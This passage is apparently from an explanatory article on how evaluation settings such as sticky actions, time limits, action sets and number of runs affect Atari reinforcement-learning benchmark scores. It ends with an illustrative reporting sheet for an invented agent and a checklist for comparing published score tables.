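Gorila's second median depends on how one counts Video Pinball, where human normalisation fails. Nair and colleagues conclude that Gorila generalises better to unfamiliar situations, perhaps because its 100 actors see more of each game. That is plausible, but the human-start test also had a longer time limit, and each Gorila score averages five runs while each DQN score comes from one. Comparing Gorila's no-op score with DQN's human-start score would roughly double Gorila's apparent advantage.

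Machado and colleagues retrained DQN, so their scores differ from the 2015 ones through new training as well as new settings. At 200 million frames, their DQN scored lower than the original in 32 of the 49 games, higher in 16 and the same in one:

| Game | 2015 DQN, no-op starts | 2015 DQN, human starts | DQN in the benchmark of Machado and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,012 | 125 | 2,867 |
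| Atlantis | 85,950 | 76,108 | 232,443 |
| Breakout | 401 | 304 | 35 |
| Pong | 18.9 | 16.2 | 15.1 |
| Road Runner | 18,257 | 9,264 | 42,028 |
| Seaquest | 5,286 | 2,794 | 1,486 |

Machado and colleagues mention lower scores only on Breakout, Gopher and Pong, probably because they are counting games where the scores of both DQN and Sarsa(λ) fell. At least seven settings changed between the first and last columns, so we can't tell from these figures how much each one contributed. The changes also don't all work in one direction, and no correction factor would convert one column into another.

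### Rainbow and the time limit

Toromanoff and colleagues retrained Rainbow with sticky actions, all 18 actions available and no information about lost lives, but kept the original paper's 30-minute episode limit. On a scale where random play is 0% and the human world record is 100%, Rainbow's median score over 58 games fell from 4.20% to 2.61%, and its mean from 24.10% to 17.09%.

The 1.59-point drop in the median is nearly as large as the improvement from DQN to Rainbow, which took several years and is about 1.8 points when both follow the stricter rules. The drop is unlikely to be due to chance, because when Toromanoff and colleagues trained five runs on 14 of the games, the median varied between runs with a standard deviation of only about 0.2 points. However, their Rainbow was a new implementation, and the original paper had reported its best checkpoints, so the drop is not due to the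 three game settings alone.

Their test isolates the effect of the time limit better, because they scored the same training runs under three limits. Rainbow-IQN is their improved version of Rainbow.

| Time limit | Rainbow, median | Rainbow, mean | Rainbow-IQN, median | Rainbow-IQN, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 2.35% | 14.86% | 2.61% | 17.62% |
| 30 minutes | 2.61% | 17.09% | 2.81% | 20.18% |
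| None | 2.83% | 24.54% | 3.13% | 30.89% |

Rainbow-IQN has the higher score in every row. But its median with a 5-minute limit is the same as Rainbow's with a 30-minute limit, so a paper that mixed the two limits would report a tie.

In easy games such as Atlantis and Enduro, where a good agent never dies, a 30-minute score is about six times a 5-minute one. A time limit can also hide differences between agents. The agents Rainbow, IQN and Ape-X have almost identical published scores on Atlantis and Video Pinball because all three were still playing when time ran out. Toromanoff and colleagues believe that the best published Atlantis score, 2,311,815 for PPO, is an error, since it seems impossible to reach in 30 minutes.

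SABER therefore removes the limit on game length (in practice, it uses 100 hours) and stops a game early only after five minutes without any reward. This also makes the comparison with world records fairer, because people set those records over several hours of play. On the usual human-normalised scale, the median world record is about 4,400%, while Rainbow's median is about 200%. An agent that is "superhuman" on this scale can still be far below the best human players.

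### The argument for one standard

Researchers copy old scores because retraining takes a lot of computation, but a copied score can be compared with a new one only if both were measured the same way. Machado and colleagues argue that a shared protocol would make copied scores comparable and let everyone use each benchmark result without repeating the computation. As a start, they published DQN and Sarsa(λ) results for 60 games, with full learning curves.

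Repeating training runs takes a lot of computing time. Nagarajan and colleagues needed 2 to 3.5 days on a graphics card for each run. At that rate, five runs on each of 57 games would take 1.6 to 2.7 years of computing per algorithm. Toromanoff and colleagues needed about a year per algorithm for just one run per game, so they did five runs on only 14 games.

Retraining the baseline in the same code, as Nagarajan and colleagues did, makes a common standard less necessary. It also accounts for software differences that no protocol lists. However, researchers may tune their own method more carefully than the baseline. Nagarajan and colleagues limited this problem by starting from the tuned settings of Double DQN and changing few of them. Copying baseline scores from a shared benchmark takes less compute, and may be the only option for a group with one or two graphics cards.

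Besides sticky actions and scoring during training, Machado and colleagues recommend several rules that affect comparisons:

- **Tune on separate games.** Experimenters should choose settings such as the learning rate on a few training games and then run the other games once. Otherwise an algorithm can fit the 60 games without being good at games in general. Five games often serve for tuning: Asterix, Beam Rider, Freeway, Seaquest and Space Invaders.
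- **Count every frame, including skipped ones.** How long an agent holds each action is a choice made by its designer.
- **Ignore lives.** Training episodes should end only at game over.
- **Offer all 18 actions.** A reduced set tells the agent in advance which buttons matter. Toromanoff and colleagues add that the reduced set for some games differs between versions of the software, which once caused trouble for someone trying to reproduce DQN's Breakout score.

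Researchers follow the tuning rule unevenly. Nair and colleagues tuned on Breakout, Pong and Seaquest and included all three in their results. Badia and colleagues chose several settings by looking at Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall!, and their main result is the first positive score on Pitfall! without demonstrations or hand-made features. That score does not show how well the method would do on a hard game its designers had not looked at. Marking the tuning games in the results table would let readers see which scores have this limitation.

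### Objections

A standard can keep a poor choice in use. For example, Machado and colleagues adopted the 5-minute limit, and within two years Toromanoff and colleagues argued that it made strong agents impossible to tell apart. But changing a standard prevents comparison with scores published under the old one. SABER's scores can't be compared with the earlier benchmark unless the experimenter also records scores at five minutes, as its designers did.

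The rules can also interact badly. Toromanoff and colleagues suspect that an agent without the life signal waits longer at Breakout's frozen screen before pressing fire, and that having 18 actions to try makes fire harder to find. While the agent waits, its stored experience fills up with frozen screens. Toromanoff and colleagues still keep both rules.

The right protocol depends on whether the aim is to find a good solution in a simulator or to learn in an unpredictable world. The developers of Go-Explore trained their agent in a deterministic game and argued for separate benchmarks with and without randomness in training. Toromanoff and colleagues prefer the same conditions in training and testing, because the two match in real tasks. Protocols also differ in training length, with Atari 100k stopping at 400,000 frames per game and Machado and colleagues setting their first reporting point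 at 10 million.

Comparing the listed settings won't reveal every problem. On Asterix, the emulator returns a reward of minus one million when the score passes a million, so an agent that plays almost perfectly ends with an arbitrary score, and a weaker agent can appear to beat it. Video Pinball and Defender have the same fault. Battle Zone sometimes freezes permanently, and Toromanoff and colleagues saw random play continue for more than 20 hours without a reward or the game ending. They also found that two common image libraries shrink the screen slightly differently.

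### How far researchers follow the standard

Researchers have adopted sticky actions more widely than the other recommendations. Dopamine, the 2018 framework, used them and followed most of the others, but kept the reduced action sets, which should make the games easier. Seven years later, Nagarajan and colleagues report that most research with sticky actions still uses reduced action sets. Two papers that both report sticky actions may therefore use different action sets. Many other papers use NoFrameskip-v4, which has no sticky actions.

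The SABER scale has spread too. *Generalized Data Distribution Iteration* (2022) uses it to list mean and median scores for twelve systems, including DQN, Rainbow, Never Give Up and SimPLe, an agent designed to learn from very little play. Dividing by a world record does not correct for differences in the time limit, the action set or the amount of training, so two numbers on the SABER scale are comparable only if both agents also followed the SABER protocol.

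### A reporting sheet

This sheet covers one game for an invented agent, Kestrel, which outputs action probabilities. A paper on many games would give the shared settings once and put the run scores in an appendix.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Kestrel plays Breakout better than PPO after 200 million frames |
| Game | ALE/Breakout-v5, sticky actions at 0.25, same starting state, new seed for every game |
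| Controls | All 18 actions, 4 frames per action |
| End of episode | Game over; no information about lives |
| Time limit | 30 minutes; 61 of 2,000 test games reached it, all by Kestrel's run 2 under greedy play |
| Training | 200 million frames (50 million decisions), rewards clipped to −1, 0 or 1 |
| Tuning | Four learning rates on Asterix, Beam Rider, Freeway, Seaquest and Space Invaders; same search for PPO |
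| Runs | 5 per agent, none left out |
| Weights tested | Final checkpoint |
| Test games | 100 per run under each action rule |
| Kestrel, sampled at T = 1 | 212, 148, 305, 187, 238; mean 218, standard deviation 59 |
| Kestrel, greedy | 190, 41, 288, 175, 226; mean 184 |
| PPO, sampled at T = 1 | 160, 214, 121, 189, 171; mean 171, standard deviation 35 |
| PPO, greedy | 148, 190, 97, 176, 139; mean 150 |
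| Source of PPO scores | Retrained in the same code with the settings above |
| Smallest detectable gap | About 86 points with 5 runs per agent (sampled play) |
| Human-normalised score | 719%, using 1.7 for random play and 31.8 for a professional, both measured without sticky actions |
| Computation | 150 days on one graphics card: 30 for the ten runs, 120 for tuning |

Kestrel's lead under sampled play is 47 points, or 27%, which is too small to detect reliably with five runs. The claim in the top row is therefore unproven, and the experimenter should do more runs or report the result as uncertain. The time-limit row helps explain the greedy score of 41. Run 2 probably stalled without pressing fire in many of its games, which is a different fault from playing badly.

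### Checking someone else's table

A mismatch between two tests doesn't always make the comparison useless. Sticky actions usually lower scores, and picking the best checkpoint raises them. If a new agent with sticky actions and final weights beats an old score from the best checkpoint in a fixed game, its lead is probably real, because both differences worked against it. If the new agent had the easier test, its lead may come from the settings. A reader can take the checks in this order:

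1. Find out who ran the older method. If the researchers retrained it under the settings of the new one, go straight to step 6.
2. Convert both training budgets to frames, counting skipped ones.
3. Compare the game versions: sticky actions or not, how games start, and which actions are available.
4. Compare the time limits. Nearly identical high scores from several agents suggest that they all ran out of time.
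5. Compare which weights produced each score, and how the agents chose their actions.
6. Count the training runs and set the gap between the scores against the spread between runs. If either score comes from a single run, its spread is unknown.
7. Look for the games used in tuning, and see whether the lead survives without them.
8. For human-normalised scores, check that both papers used the same human and random scores.
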